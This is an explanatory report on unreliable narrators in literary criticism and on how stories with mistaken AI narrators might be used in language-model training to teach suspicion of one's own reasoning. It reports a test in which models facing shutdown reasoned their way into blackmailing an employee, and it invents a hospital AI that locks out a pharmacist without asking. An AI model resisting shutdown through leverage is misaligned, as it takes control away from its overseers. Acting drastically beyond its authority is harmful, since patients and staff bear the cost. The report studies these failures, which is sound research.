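# Unreliable AI Narrators: Showing Flawed Reasoning from the Inside

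## What an unreliable narrator is and how stories reach a language model

An unreliable narrator is a storyteller who reports, interprets or judges events wrongly or insufficiently by the standards of the work. Readers come to see the error, often before the narrator does, and sometimes the narrator never sees it. The critic Wayne Booth named the device in 1961, though novelists had used it for centuries. Most such narrators speak in the first person. An unreliable AI narrator is a machine character that explains what it did and why, giving reasons that seem sound to it but turn out to be mistaken.

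The unreliable narrator is now of practical interest because AI systems learn partly from stories. At least one developer generates fiction for training, and the stories it has described show AI characters behaving well. A story in which an AI instead reasons its way into a mistake might make a system warier of its own convincing arguments than an onlooker's explanation of the same mistake would, but it might also teach the system to make that mistake.

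### A butler who explains himself

Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* (1989), is a familiar human example of an unreliable narrator. On a driving trip in 1956, he looks back on decades of service to Lord Darlington, an aristocrat whose efforts to reconcile Britain with Germany ended in support for the Nazi regime. Stevens believes that a great butler has "dignity", which he defines as never dropping the professional role, whatever he feels. When Darlington ordered the dismissal of two Jewish housemaids, Stevens privately disagreed but kept quiet, and he rebuked the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, for objecting aloud. He recounts these events clearly enough for a reader to follow, but he misinterprets them, presenting his silence as an example of dignity.

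Fonioková (2006), in *The butler's suspicious dignity*, reads Stevens as a man who deceives himself but doesn't intend to lie. The evidence against him comes from his own account. He says that a butler must always be ready to represent his house, then describes denying three times that he had worked for Darlington. He judges a butler's greatness partly by the employer's moral standing, but his own loyalty left him unable to judge that standing. A reader who compares such passages arrives at a version of Stevens's life that he is trying not to tell.

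Critics attribute that second version to the implied author, the author as a reader infers them from the text. The implied author's standards show where the narrator goes wrong. Critics disagree about whether Stevens is unreliable. Schwarz called him imperceptive instead, because he is not untruthful. Dan Shen rejects this distinction in the handbook entry *Unreliability*, arguing that an honest narrator's account is still unreliable if it fails to report, interpret or judge correctly. Shen's broader definition suits AI characters better, because the narrators this report considers are sincere. A fallible narrator is one misled by circumstances or limited knowledge, without dishonesty or bad character. Stevens fits that description only in part, since pride and shame also mislead him.

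### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions move closer to the words that actually follow. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a vast mixture of books, news, computer code and online discussion. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task produces such broad abilities. Predicting the next line of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some ability to multiply. Continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants requires keeping track of what each of them knows and wants. It also requires modeling what Marks and colleagues call the story's "implicit author", a notion close to the implied author in literary criticism.

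In post-training, the last stage, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the model more likely to give helpful, accurate replies and less likely to give harmful ones. Between pretraining and post-training, many developers now add midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as an intermediate phase on more specialised text, mixed with some general text, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the finetuning that follows. Some midtraining aims to shape the model's character and conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model trains on documents about the facts, rules or motivations that should influence its later behaviour. These documents have no chat formatting and are mixed in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text.

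Another language model often writes the documents for this kind of training. The method, called synthetic document finetuning, trains a model further on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a typical version, in which one model writes news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that all treat a chosen claim as true, and a second model trains on them. In the main experiments, the second model trained once on each of 10,000 documents.

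Stories can serve as such documents too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which one set contained about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The researchers used fiction because a narrator can describe a character's inner state and decision process, so the training text includes the reasons for an act as well as the act. Chat transcripts leave less room for those reasons.

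Unreliable narration fits this method awkwardly because synthetic documents normally presuppose the intended lesson throughout. An unreliable narrator's account presupposes the wrong lesson, and readers have to infer the right one.

Stories also reach models without anyone planning it. *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* are among the writing that developers draw on, and some researchers suspect that stories about rebellious machines make rebellious behaviour more likely. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls that idea still "pretty hypothetical", but thinks the mechanism is probably real. Stories can also reach a model through training data in chat format. Each training example in the experiments of *Story Imprinting* (2026) is a short exchange in which a user asks for a story and the model writes one.

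### The Assistant as a character

A chat model answers questions in the voice of a particular character, the Assistant, who is helpful, polite and aware of being an AI. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional heroes and robots, and post-training selects one of them and refines it. On this view, the Assistant is something like a character in a story that the language model is writing. Anthropic adds, in a summary for general readers, that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

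The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious. The same training no longer had this broad effect when the user's request explicitly called for insecure code, because the code was then evidence only of following instructions. So a model can learn different things from a bad act depending on its context, and in an unreliable narrator's story, the story is the context for the narrator's bad reasoning.

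It is harder to say how a model will interpret the frame. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and intend the character to be wrong, may share the error, or may lack the skill to write a better-informed character. The sentence may also serve another purpose, such as carrying a coded message. Literary unreliability is normally the first case. According to *Unreliability*, fiction writers mostly plant the error on purpose, while in other kinds of narrative it more often comes from the author's own limits. A model that learns from an unreliable AI narrator has to infer that the author intended the error. If it infers instead that the author shares the error, it learns that water boils at 50°C.

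Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model might have aims of its own behind the character. *Story Imprinting* reports experiments in which the Assistant picked up quirks, such as a tendency to bring up bees when told not to do something, from human characters in third-person stories. An account in which training examples reveal the Assistant's identity does not obviously predict this transfer, because such stories contain no direct evidence about who the Assistant is.

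### Why a developer would want self-suspicion

Self-suspicion is a readiness to check one's own reasoning when it feels convincing, especially before a drastic or unusual act. The need for it is clearest in reasoning that lacks it, such as an example Kutasov and colleagues reproduce from a test. In the test, a model handles a company's email under orders to serve American interests. The model learns from the emails that it is about to be shut down and that Kyle, the employee responsible, is having an affair.

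Models that resorted to blackmail often reasoned that their goal was to serve American interests and that they could not do so if they were decommissioned. They concluded that they had to prevent the shutdown and that the affair was their most effective leverage. The reasoning described the plan as "an ethical gray area" and acknowledged that it could count as blackmail, then noted the high stakes and continued. Each step is somewhat plausible given the one before, and a fact check would find no errors. The flaw is the unexamined assumption that having a goal entitles the system to protect its ability to pursue it. The models might have stopped if they had considered that reasoning which ends in blackmail has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if they couldn't yet identify where.

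After training on examples of good ethical advice, the model reasoned quite differently in the same test. It listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, noted that senior management had approved the shutdown, and chose to comply. This reasoning is plainly better, but it is not quite self-suspicion, because the model used good values to reach a good conclusion and never treated an argument's persuasiveness as a reason for caution. A system with sound values but without that caution could still be persuaded by a subtly bad argument for overriding them.

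A developer would want the habit because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a system might act harmfully. A disposition to distrust arguments for drastic acts could extend to cases that a specific rule, such as one against blackmail, doesn't cover. Anthropic's guiding document for Claude, which the company calls a constitution, has moved in that general direction. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the January 2026 version as teaching the chatbot "how to think, not just what to do". The definition focuses on drastic and unusual acts because a system that doubted every step would never finish a task, and one that doubted its good arguments as readily as its bad ones would be no safer.

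### Four ways to tell the same mistake

Suppose a writer wants to turn the blackmail episode into a story that teaches this habit. An unaware narrator, meaning a first-person narrator who never discovers the error, would recount how it weighed its duty, wrote to Kyle and saved its mission, and would end the story content. Nobody in the story objects, so readers can detect the error only from signs the narrator lets slip, such as how quickly it passes over the words "gray area". Seeing an error that the narrator does not is called dramatic irony, but readers who miss the signs get only an argument for blackmail.

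A retrospective narrator also speaks as "I" but looks back on an error that it now recognises. It can admit the error in the first line, or it can delay the admission and present the old reasoning as persuasively as possible, so that readers accept it too and discover the error with the character or afterwards. This report calls that effect "shared mistake". Stevens falls between these two kinds. He defends himself for most of the novel, then tells a stranger on a seafront bench that Lord Darlington at least made his own mistakes, and that Stevens can't say even that about himself.

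In a third-person inside view, someone else tells the story but presents the reasoning only as it seems to the AI. The narrator might say that the stakes were high and only one option remained. The two first-person tellings are also inside views. The last possibility is outside correction, in which someone other than the reasoner identifies and explains the error. For example, an engineer might write in an incident report that the system had treated its goal as permission to resist shutdown, and that it should have stopped when blackmail appeared among its options.

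Careless comparisons of these tellings are misleading because the outside correction differs from the unaware narrator's account in two ways: it has a different point of view, and it explicitly identifies the fault. If readers learned more from the engineer's report, it might be only because the engineer names the fault. The retrospective narrator is useful because it can give the same diagnosis in the first person. A fair test would keep the wording of the correction nearly constant and vary who delivers it.

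### What a reader learns and what a model learns

The claim that such stories teach caution can be about human readers or about models in training, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A person reading Stevens's narration can stop at a sentence, doubt it, and compare it with earlier pages. By default, training makes the model more likely to produce the text as written, including the narrator's bad reasoning, and has no step for identifying what the narrator got wrong.

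A language model may still pick up the irony. If predicting a story well requires modeling its implicit author, then training can capture the distance between author and narrator. *Story Imprinting* suggests that models can learn what a story only implies, since the Assistant took on characters' preferences that the narration conveyed only through body language. But the Assistant also took on more from characters who resembled it, and a courteous, well-meaning AI narrator resembles it closely, so it could absorb the narrator's confidence as easily as the author's doubt. Making the narrator an AI may matter less than expected, though, because in preliminary trials stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did.

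Even a model that fully understands the irony might not apply it to itself, just as many readers see Stevens's mistakes but never question their own employer. Baines and colleagues found that models could still describe and endorse a set of rules in conversation after a little finetuning against those rules had changed their behavior. A model might likewise write an excellent essay on where an AI narrator went wrong, then follow a similar argument to its conclusion while working on a task.

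No published experiment appears to have trained a model on unreliable AI narrators and then measured whether it checks its own reasoning more often. In the nearest work, Kutasov and colleagues used stories about AIs that behave admirably, and *Story Imprinting* used short scenes between human characters. Neither was designed around an AI whose own sincere reasoning fails.

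## How literary theory classifies narrators who are wrong

No experiment has directly tested how a story with a mistaken AI narrator affects its readers, so any answer has to start with literary criticism. Critics have spent more than sixty years classifying the ways a narrator can be wrong. Their distinctions matter here because different kinds of error seem to draw different responses from readers, and only some of those responses resemble self-suspicion.

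### Distance and collusion

Booth (1983), in *The Rhetoric of Fiction*, keeps the definition he first published in 1961. A reliable narrator "speaks for or acts in accordance with the norms of the work", and an unreliable one does not. These norms are those of the implied author, and they cover more than morals. Booth pictures reading as a silent dialogue among the author, the narrator, the other characters and the reader. The distance between any two of them can be moral, intellectual, aesthetic or physical. Mark Twain admires Huckleberry Finn's character but understands far more than Huck does. William Faulkner is morally distant from Jason Compson, the bigot and thief who narrates part of *The Sound and the Fury*. Booth thinks the distance between narrator and implied author is probably the most important for practical criticism, because once readers discover it, the meaning of everything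 the narrator has told them changes.

An unreliable narrator is usually mistaken rather than lying. Booth calls this *inconscience*, a word he borrows from Henry James. The narrator may be wrong about something, or may believe he has qualities that the author denies him. Huck makes the opposite mistake, thinking he is wicked while Twain silently praises him.

The gap can also occur in third-person narration. Booth holds that any sustained inside view temporarily turns a character into a narrator, so he can treat Jane Austen's Emma Woodhouse as a kind of narrator even though Austen writes about her in the third person. Most later theorists have kept to first-person narrators, but *Revisiting ‘Third-Person’ Narrative Unreliability* (Álvarez-Amorós, 2021) returns to Booth to argue for a more inclusive approach.

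When a mistaken narrator does all the talking, the author has to inform readers without the narrator realizing it. Faulkner's Jason Compson, for instance, assures an acquaintance that he has nothing against Jews as individuals, only against the race, and offers this as proof of his fairness. Faulkner adds no comment, so readers see for themselves what is wrong with Jason's logic. Booth says the pleasure they take in doing so combines pride in what they know, ridicule of the narrator, and a sense of collusion with the author.

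### Six ways of being wrong

Booth wrote mostly about narrators who misstate facts or misjudge right and wrong. James Phelan and Mary Patricia Martin, in a 1999 essay on *The Remains of the Day*, gave equal weight to narrators who misunderstand. In their account, a narrator reports what happened, interprets what it meant, and evaluates whether it was good or bad. Errors in reporting concern facts and events, errors in interpreting concern knowledge and perception, and errors in evaluating concern ethics. A narrator can do each of these three tasks wrongly, or do it correctly but not go far enough, which gives six types of unreliability.

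To see the differences, suppose an AI system controls a hospital's drug cabinets. It notices a pharmacist taking out morphine at night with no electronic order on file, concludes that she is stealing, and locks her out without asking anyone. She was filling handwritten orders from a ward whose computers had failed, and the lockout left a dying patient without pain relief for four hours. Telling the story later, the system might write any of these sentences.

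| Task | Done wrongly | Done insufficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Misreporting: "No doctor had ordered the morphine." | Underreporting: "I locked the cabinet at ten past two, and then it was morning." |
| Interpreting | Misinterpreting: "She came only at night, so she must have been hiding something." | Underinterpreting: "A nurse rang four times to ask when the cabinet would open, and I noted that she was impatient." |
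| Evaluating | Misevaluating: "I was glad to have settled the matter without troubling anyone." | Underevaluating: "It was perhaps a little discourteous not to ask her first." |

The sentences on the right are harder to catch because each is true. The nurse was impatient, but everything else her calls conveyed was more important. Not asking the pharmacist was discourteous, but the other things wrong with it were more serious.

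Errors of interpretation and evaluation fit reasoning that seems sound to the reasoner. A system that infers guilt from the hour of the night has a reason for its conclusion, and from the inside a bad reason can look much like a good one. Errors of reporting fit less easily. A narrator who leaves out four phone calls to look better is being dishonest. The omission is sincere only if it results from another failure, such as having dismissed the calls as mere impatience. The false statement about the doctor is sincere because the system could not see paper orders. Phelan allows for such combinations, and *Unreliability* explains that misreporting may result from a narrator's limited knowledge or mistaken values.

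Very often the narrator reports events correctly but misinterprets them. The boy who narrates Ambrose Bierce's "Oil of Dog" accurately describes how he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, but he assumes that nature put the river there for that purpose. Ansgar Nünning discusses a subtler example in a chapter of Phelan and Rabinowitz's *A Companion to Narrative Theory* (2005). The narrator of Ian McEwan's "Dead As They Come" has fallen in love with a shop-window mannequin and goes in to buy it. He records that the saleswomen avoided his eye, smiled and glanced at each other, but he never works out why.

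In these terms, the blackmail reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues reproduced contains both a misinterpretation of what the model's goal permitted and an underevaluation of the blackmail as a "gray area". The insufficient types may be more useful than the plainly wrong ones for teaching self-suspicion. Readers can easily dismiss a narrator who sees no moral problem, but careful people also notice a problem, give it a mild name and move on.

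### Blame and sympathy

Two narrators can make the same mistake for different reasons. Greta Olson (2003) distinguishes fallible narrators, whose circumstances mislead them, from untrustworthy ones, who err because of their own dispositions. Readers tend to excuse fallible narrators and criticize untrustworthy ones more. The hospital system is fallible if it locked the cabinet because nobody had told it about paper orders. It is untrustworthy in Olson's sense if it habitually acted before asking, even though it never lied.

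Critics describe Olson's distinction in slightly different ways. Nünning draws it between narrators whose account of the facts is suspect and narrators whose judgement is unsound. On that reading, a system that had every relevant fact and still reasoned badly would be untrustworthy, even if its intentions were innocent. Shen's summary in *Unreliability* emphasises causes, and Shen would prefer the plainer labels "circumstantially unreliable" and "dispositionally unreliable".

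The responses that Olson describes may not teach readers to doubt their own reasoning. Readers who excuse the system for lacking data may conclude only that someone should connect it to the paper orders. Readers who condemn its character may learn something about that character but nothing about themselves. A more promising narrator would have incomplete information, as every reasoner does, and would be at fault for feeling certain anyway. Readers could not blame everything on the missing data, and they would find it harder to see the narrator as unlike themselves.

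Phelan (2007) classifies unreliability by its effect on the distance between the narrator and the readers the author has in mind. Estranging unreliability increases that distance, while bonding unreliability reduces it, so that readers see the error but still feel closer to the narrator. Jason Compson's remark about Jews is estranging, while Huck's conviction that he is wicked is bonding and fits a subtype Phelan calls "sincere but misguided self-deprecation".

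Of Phelan's six subtypes of bonding, "partial progress towards the norm" is the most relevant to stories about learning from error. The narrator's judgement has moved closer to the implied author's but still differs from it. After his admission on the seafront bench, Stevens resolves to practise bantering for his new employer. The hospital system might write, "I should have looked for a paper order before I locked the cabinet." This is an improvement, but it assumes that the lockout would have been fine if the search had turned up nothing, and the system still has not considered asking the pharmacist.

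A story of this kind shows readers an example of self-correction and leaves some of the correcting to them. It also avoids suggesting that one confession makes a reasoner safe. The risk is that readers who like the narrator will mistake the partial correction for a complete one. This could be a problem in a training story, because the model might learn only to "look for a paper order first", which is a rule about pharmacies, when the developer wanted it to learn a habit of checking its own certainty.

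### One account or two

Per Krogh Hansen (2007) classifies unreliable narrators by where the evidence against them comes from. Unreliability is intranarrational when the evidence lies within the narrator's own account, as it does with Stevens, and internarrational when it comes from a second narrator whose version contrasts with the first. The hospital story would become internarrational if its next chapter gave the pharmacist's account of the same night.

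Hansen also has a category for narrators whom readers recognise as familiar types, such as the madman or the innocent, and another for errors that readers detect only through knowledge they bring to the text. Shen objects to the first because readers usually decide that a narrator is mad from what he says, without comparing him with madmen in other books. The second, Shen argues, changes the basis of the classification by making it depend on the reader, and different readers may interpret the same contradiction quite differently.

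The distinction between one account and two is still useful because checking one's own reasoning is an intranarrational task. A system about to lock a cabinet has only its own version of events, not the pharmacist's, so it must look for flaws within that version, such as a conclusion stronger than its evidence or a mild word for a serious act. Readers of a single-narrator story have the same restriction. Readers of a two-narrator story can find the error by comparing versions, which is good practice for a judge or a journalist. It might also teach the perhaps equally sound habit of asking for the other version before acting.

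A second narrator may not provide what this report calls outside correction. The pharmacist might describe her night without ever mentioning the system's reasoning, leaving readers to work out what had gone wrong with it. Booth also distinguishes corrections that come from within the action, where the narrator can hear them and may change course, from those that reach only the reader. If the pharmacist confronts the system and it keeps defending itself, readers learn something about its stubbornness that they could not learn from a report filed after its removal.

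### In the text or in the reader

Hansen's last category touches on the longest-running dispute in the field, over whether unreliability belongs to the text at all. Booth, Phelan and Shen hold that the author builds the gap between narrator and implied author into the work, and readers may find it or miss it. Tamar Yacobi regards unreliability as a hypothesis that readers form to explain something odd in a text, and a faulty narrator is only one of the explanations available.

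Yacobi's own chapter in Phelan and Rabinowitz's collection describes five mechanisms for resolving such oddities. Suppose that the hospital system mentions the nurse's four calls and later states that nobody objected to the lockout. A reader could resolve the contradiction in any of these ways:

- **Perspectival:** the narrator is deceiving itself, and the author intends readers to notice.
- **Existential:** in the world of this story, a telephone call to a machine does not count as an objection.
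- **Generic:** the story is a farce, and characters in farces forget whatever the plot needs them to forget.
- **Functional:** the contradiction serves some purpose of the work, such as making the ending abrupt.
- **Genetic:** the author forgot about the calls.

When Marks and colleagues' character misstates the boiling point of water, a reader can attribute the error to the character (the perspectival explanation) or to a mistake by the author (the genetic explanation). Only the perspectival explanation makes the narrator unreliable. A set of several thousand machine-written stories will probably contain some accidental errors alongside the deliberate ones, so its reader, human or machine, has more reason to suspect the author than a reader of Ishiguro has.

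Yacobi tests the scheme on Leo Tolstoy's *The Kreutzer Sonata*, in which a nobleman named Pozdnyshev tells a fellow passenger on a train why he murdered his wife. He has concluded that sexual intercourse is the root of social evils and that people should give it up, even within marriage. Some readers take him for Tolstoy's spokesman, some think him deluded, and others blame Tolstoy for the confusion. Serious evidence suggests that Tolstoy agreed with him. The epigraph quotes Christ on lust and celibacy, the passenger's objections fade until he is moved to tears, and Tolstoy published an afterword defending much the same doctrine. Readers on the other side point to Pozdnyshev's jealousy and contradictions. For example, he blames men for pursuing women, then blames women for capturing husbands.

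Critics have disagreed for more than a century about whether the author endorses this argument. An author who wants readers to reject a narrator's reasoning evidently cannot rely on its strangeness or on the narrator having killed someone.

In *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration*, which predates his chapter for the *Companion*, Nünning attacked the concept of the implied author. He argued that nobody can locate the implied author's norms, and that critics who claim to measure a narrator against them in practice use their own idea of normal behaviour. One of these critics, William Riggan, appealed openly to "basic common sense and human decency". By that standard, a reader who shares the narrator's values will see nothing wrong. Nünning's example was that a pederast would find nothing amiss in *Lolita*, Vladimir Nabokov's novel in which Humbert Humbert describes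 his abuse of a young girl.

Shen replies that this reader has misread the book by letting his own norms override those of the implied author, and that Humbert remains unreliable whatever the reader thinks. Shen adds that Yacobi and Nünning both slip back into the older view when they analyse particular texts, where they write of signals and of unreliability that is hard to "detect", as though it were there to be found. Phelan similarly objects that it makes little sense to treat an inconsistency as a signal unless somebody designed it as one. Nünning largely accepted these objections, and his chapter in Phelan and Rabinowitz's collection treats unreliability as the joint product of an author, a text with clues in it, and a reader with their own standards.

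Shen has the stronger argument about what "unreliable" should mean, since otherwise a sufficiently corrupt reader could make any narrator reliable. But Nünning's remark still holds as a claim about who will notice the error, which matters more for teaching. The reader who most needs a story about an AI overstepping its authority is the one who finds the AI's argument convincing. A system that already shared the blackmailing model's assumption would read the model's narrative as an account of a competent decision under pressure. Shen could call that a misreading, but the system would still have received another example of the reasoning the story was meant to discredit. An engineer's report is less likely to fail this way because it explicitly states the standard the narrator violated, though readers may still reject that standard.

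### What the theory predicts about teaching

Readers who notice the error in Jason Compson's remark judge him correctly without having to examine themselves. Their enjoyment may even discourage self-examination, because it depends on belonging to the group that understood. Booth observes that we always think of some other reader as the one who is taken in. He also worries that ironic narration lends itself to a snobbery that nobody would tolerate if an author expressed it openly. An AI narrator unaware of its errors could have the same effect, leaving readers confident that they could never reason like that foolish machine rather than suspicious of their own reasoning.

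Booth's account contains a reply to this worry. He thinks that supplying the moral judgement an author has withheld is among the most rewarding things a reader can do and draws on the reader's best abilities. A reader who works out unaided why the lockout was wrong has practised finding a flaw in a plausible argument, which an engineer's report would not have required. Self-suspicion requires that skill, but it also requires a willingness to use it on one's own arguments, and irony at a narrator's expense does not obviously create that willingness.

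Sympathy for a flawed character might lead readers to suspect their own reasoning. Emma Woodhouse interferes in other people's lives out of vanity, and Booth thinks that readers would dislike her if they saw her only from outside. But Austen shows events through Emma's eyes, so readers hope for her happiness. When a friend suggests that Mr Knightley may marry, Emma lists objections, including the loss to her little nephew, who stands to inherit the estate. She doesn't realise that she wants to marry Knightley herself. Readers see through her objections and like her anyway, and Booth compares their indulgence to the tolerance people have for their own faults. Readers who recognise themselves in Emma are better placed to learn from her than readers who despise Jason are to learn from him. However, self-suspicion is partly meant to overcome people's tolerance of their own faults.

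A writer can also try to make readers share the narrator's mistake before exposing it. Booth sees this mainly as a danger, and *Lolita* is one of his main examples. Humbert presents his "paradise" with the girl in long, vivid scenes. His remorse comes late, and he states it without dramatising it. The critic Lionel Trilling could not accept it as genuine, and Booth expects that for many readers no final recantation will cancel the earlier scenes. If Booth is right, a retrospective AI narrator that argues brilliantly for ten pages and repents in a paragraph will mostly have taught readers the argument. The correction would need scenes of its own, such as the pharmacist at the locked cabinet, the nurse on the telephone and the patient waiting.

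Literary theory cannot settle which of these effects would be stronger, because critics rely mostly on their own reading and their arguments with one another. To show that readers can miss an author's irony, Booth cites a friend who, as an adolescent, used Aldous Huxley's novels as pornography, including the satirical orgies of *Brave New World*. The anecdote shows that such misreadings happen, but finding out how often, or whether readers who do catch an irony become less critical of themselves, would take experiments with real readers. The predictions also depend on pride, snobbery and affection, which a language model trained on a text may not have in any form. A story that made people smug could therefore still make a model more careful, or the reverse.

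## How a story makes mistaken reasoning look sound

Readers take a narrator's mistake seriously only if the reasoning looks sound and the story contains the evidence against it. Detective novelists have long used techniques for doing both, and critics have found subtler versions in Austen and Ishiguro. An invented example makes these techniques easier to compare because its error is a single mistake in arithmetic.

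An AI system manages the room bookings at a public library. In September it takes 900 bookings a week and receives 40 complaints, mostly from people who found someone else in their room. It then starts requiring two days' notice for every booking. By November complaints are down to 12 a week, and the system concludes that users are content. But bookings have fallen by more than three-quarters, to 200 a week, and complaints have risen from 4.4% of bookings to 6%.

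### Evidence without emphasis

Agatha Christie was expert at showing readers a clue without letting them notice what it meant. Emmott and Alexander (2014), in *Foregrounding, burying and plot construction*, call this "burying" and list eleven ways of doing it. A writer can mention the clue as little as possible, describe it vaguely, put it next to something more striking, or have a character call it uninteresting. A writer can also put it in a subordinate clause, where readers pay less attention to information. If readers need two facts to draw a conclusion, the writer can put them far apart, or supply one before readers know there is anything to solve.

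In Christie's "Murder in the Mews", the detective Hercule Poirot inspects the writing desk of a woman who has died of a gunshot wound. He keeps looking at a flamboyant green quill pen, which turns out to be irrelevant. Christie also mentions a pen tray to the left of the blotter and a clean sheet of blotting paper. The tray is on the left because the woman was left-handed, so she could have shot herself in the left side of the head, even though the gun was in her right hand. The paper is clean because someone removed the top sheet, which would have shown that she had written a suicide note. Readers have both facts but are looking for a murderer. Emmott and Alexander note that Christie also avoids making a false statement by writing only that Poirot "seemed" interested in the pen.

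A red herring like the quill pen draws readers' attention away from the evidence. Another technique that Emmott and Alexander describe suits a sincere AI narrator better. The writer shows the clue openly but gives it a false significance, so readers think they have already understood it. The library system might write, "Now that we take 200 bookings a week, I can answer every complaint within the hour." Readers take the figure as the explanation for the good service. This technique is also truer to life than a hidden clue, because people who reason badly often have the decisive fact but misunderstand what it is evidence of.

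### A premise that nobody examines

Readers can miss an error even when they have all the facts, because the narrator relies on an assumption it never states. The library system assumes that unhappy people complain, so it concludes from fewer complaints that fewer people are unhappy. Readers are likely to accept the assumption because it is usually true. It fails here because unhappy people can leave instead.

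*All Along…! The Pre-History of the Plot Twist in Nineteenth-Century Fiction* (Terlunen, 2022) uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "frames" to explain how such assumptions take hold. People in any social situation need to know what is going on, and frames are the ready-made answers. Once readers have a frame, such as "a rule change that worked", they fit new details into it. Terlunen compares them to a con artist's victims, who are easiest to deceive when they feel sure they understand the situation. The readers' inferences are still reasonable given what they know at the time.

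Fiction makes a premise easier to accept. According to Vera Nünning's *The Ethics of (Fictional) Form* (2015), doubting a story takes more mental effort than believing it, and readers who know a story is invented see little need to check it against what they know about the world. A writer therefore doesn't have to defend the narrator's premise, and doing so would only draw attention to it.

Stevens, Ishiguro's butler, shows how an unexamined premise can survive repeated checking. He has a letter from Miss Kenton, the former housekeeper, that he believes expresses a longing to return to Darlington Hall. *Implications of Narrative Unreliability in Kazuo Ishiguro's The Remains of the Day* (Toprak Sakız, 2019) describes how he rereads it several times and finds the same longing each time, though he later admits that she never states it. Each rereading probably feels to him like a test of his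 belief, but he already holds the belief when he reads the letter, so rereading can hardly disprove it. An AI system that reviews its own reasoning three times under the same assumption has much the same problem.

### What words and other people give away

Even when a narrator can't see its error, its language can show what it is avoiding. In *"The Remains of the Day" and Its Challenges to Theories of Unreliable Narration*, Wall (1994) argues that a narrator's verbal habits are often among the best signs of unreliability because they reveal a preoccupation. Stevens, the novel's narrator, tends to replace "I" with "one" when a subject becomes personal. Planning what to wear when he sees Miss Kenton, he explains that he must dress "in a manner worthy of one's position". When she reproaches him over the dismissal of the Jewish maids, he answers, "Naturally, one disapproved of the dismissals."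 He uses "professional" in a similar way, insisting that he has a good professional motive for driving to the part of England where she lives.

An AI narrator can have a revealing habit even without buried feelings. The library system, for example, could keep using the word "users" as its meaning changes. In September it means everyone who wants a room, and by November it means only the people who still manage to book one. The system doesn't notice the change, so it can sincerely report that its users are content. A reader who examines the word can find the error without doing any arithmetic.

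Shen cautions in *Unreliability* that Wall's test works only for some texts. It may be hard to apply to machine-written fiction, because language models tend to repeat certain phrases, and a repeated phrase may reveal nothing about the narrator.

Other characters can supply evidence that the narrator records but misreads. On the night his father is dying, Stevens keeps serving at an international conference and describes his conduct as a professional triumph. But he also reports that Lord Darlington and a guest, Mr Cardinal, asked him several times whether he was all right. Mr Cardinal also tells Stevens he looks unwell on the night he learns of Miss Kenton's engagement, which Stevens seems to consider of little importance. Toprak Sakız observes that readers learn more about Stevens's feelings from these remarks than from anything he says about himself.

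The technique depends on the narrator quoting people accurately while misunderstanding them. Accurate quotation is difficult for a butler recalling conversations from decades earlier, and some critics doubt such a narrator's quotations. An AI narrator could copy the messages from its logs. For example, a librarian might write to the system that the second floor has become very quiet, and the system might mistake this for a compliment and thank her.

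### Emma's mistakes in the third person

Emma makes the mistakes in *Emma*, but a third-person narrator tells the story. Austen often uses free indirect narration, in which the narrator adopts a character's words and judgements without marking them as the character's own. For example, "Emma thought he was charming" becomes "He was charming," which first-time readers can easily take as fact.

Emma wants her friend Harriet to marry Mr Elton, the local vicar, who is really pursuing Emma. In one paragraph of her thoughts, she notices that he does "sigh and languish" and that she receives a good share of his attentions herself. Terlunen points out that this hint comes just after Emma has decided that Mr Elton "will suit Harriet exactly" and just before she attributes his behaviour towards her to gratitude on Harriet's account. Readers who wonder about his motives therefore have an explanation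 both before and after the hint. Terlunen finds a similar arrangement in the novel's main secret, the engagement of Frank Churchill and Jane Fairfax. Misleading explanations tend to come at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs and chapters, with the hints in the middle.

Emma's brother-in-law, John Knightley, also warns her directly that Mr Elton seems to be courting her. She assures him that he is wrong and walks on, amused by "the blunders which often arise from a partial knowledge of circumstances". She knows the principle that would correct her mistake, but she applies it to him and doesn't suspect her own reasoning.

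Seymour Chatman, in *Coming to Terms* (1990), calls a character like Emma a "fallible filter". A filter is a character through whose mind the narrator presents events, and Chatman distinguishes it from "slant", the narrator's own attitudes. Emma is fallible because her perceptions mislead, although the narrator is sound. Chatman avoids calling such characters unreliable because they are living through events, not telling a story. His "fallible" is also broader than the one in "fallible narrator", since vanity misleads Emma at least as much as her circumstances do.

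With a fallible filter, the writer always has a reliable narrator who can point out the character's mistakes. The narrator of the library story could follow the system's reasoning for a page and then add, "It did not ask who had stopped coming." A first-person narrator unaware of the omission could not write that sentence. By choosing how often to add such comments, the writer can control how far readers go along with the mistake.

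Booth's chapter on *Emma* is about how Austen controls this distance. Mr Knightley's criticisms and the narrator's own remarks offset the sympathy that comes from seeing events through Emma's eyes. Austen also shows almost nothing of Jane Fairfax's thoughts. Booth argues that a sustained view of Jane's troubles would turn readers against Emma, and it would also give away Jane's secret engagement. Jane's counterpart in the library story might be a student who needs a quiet room that afternoon and can no longer book one. A paragraph of her thoughts would expose the system's error at once. Leaving her out makes the reasoning look better to readers than it is, and the system was misled in much the same way when it failed to consider her.

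### Looking back, with or without hindsight

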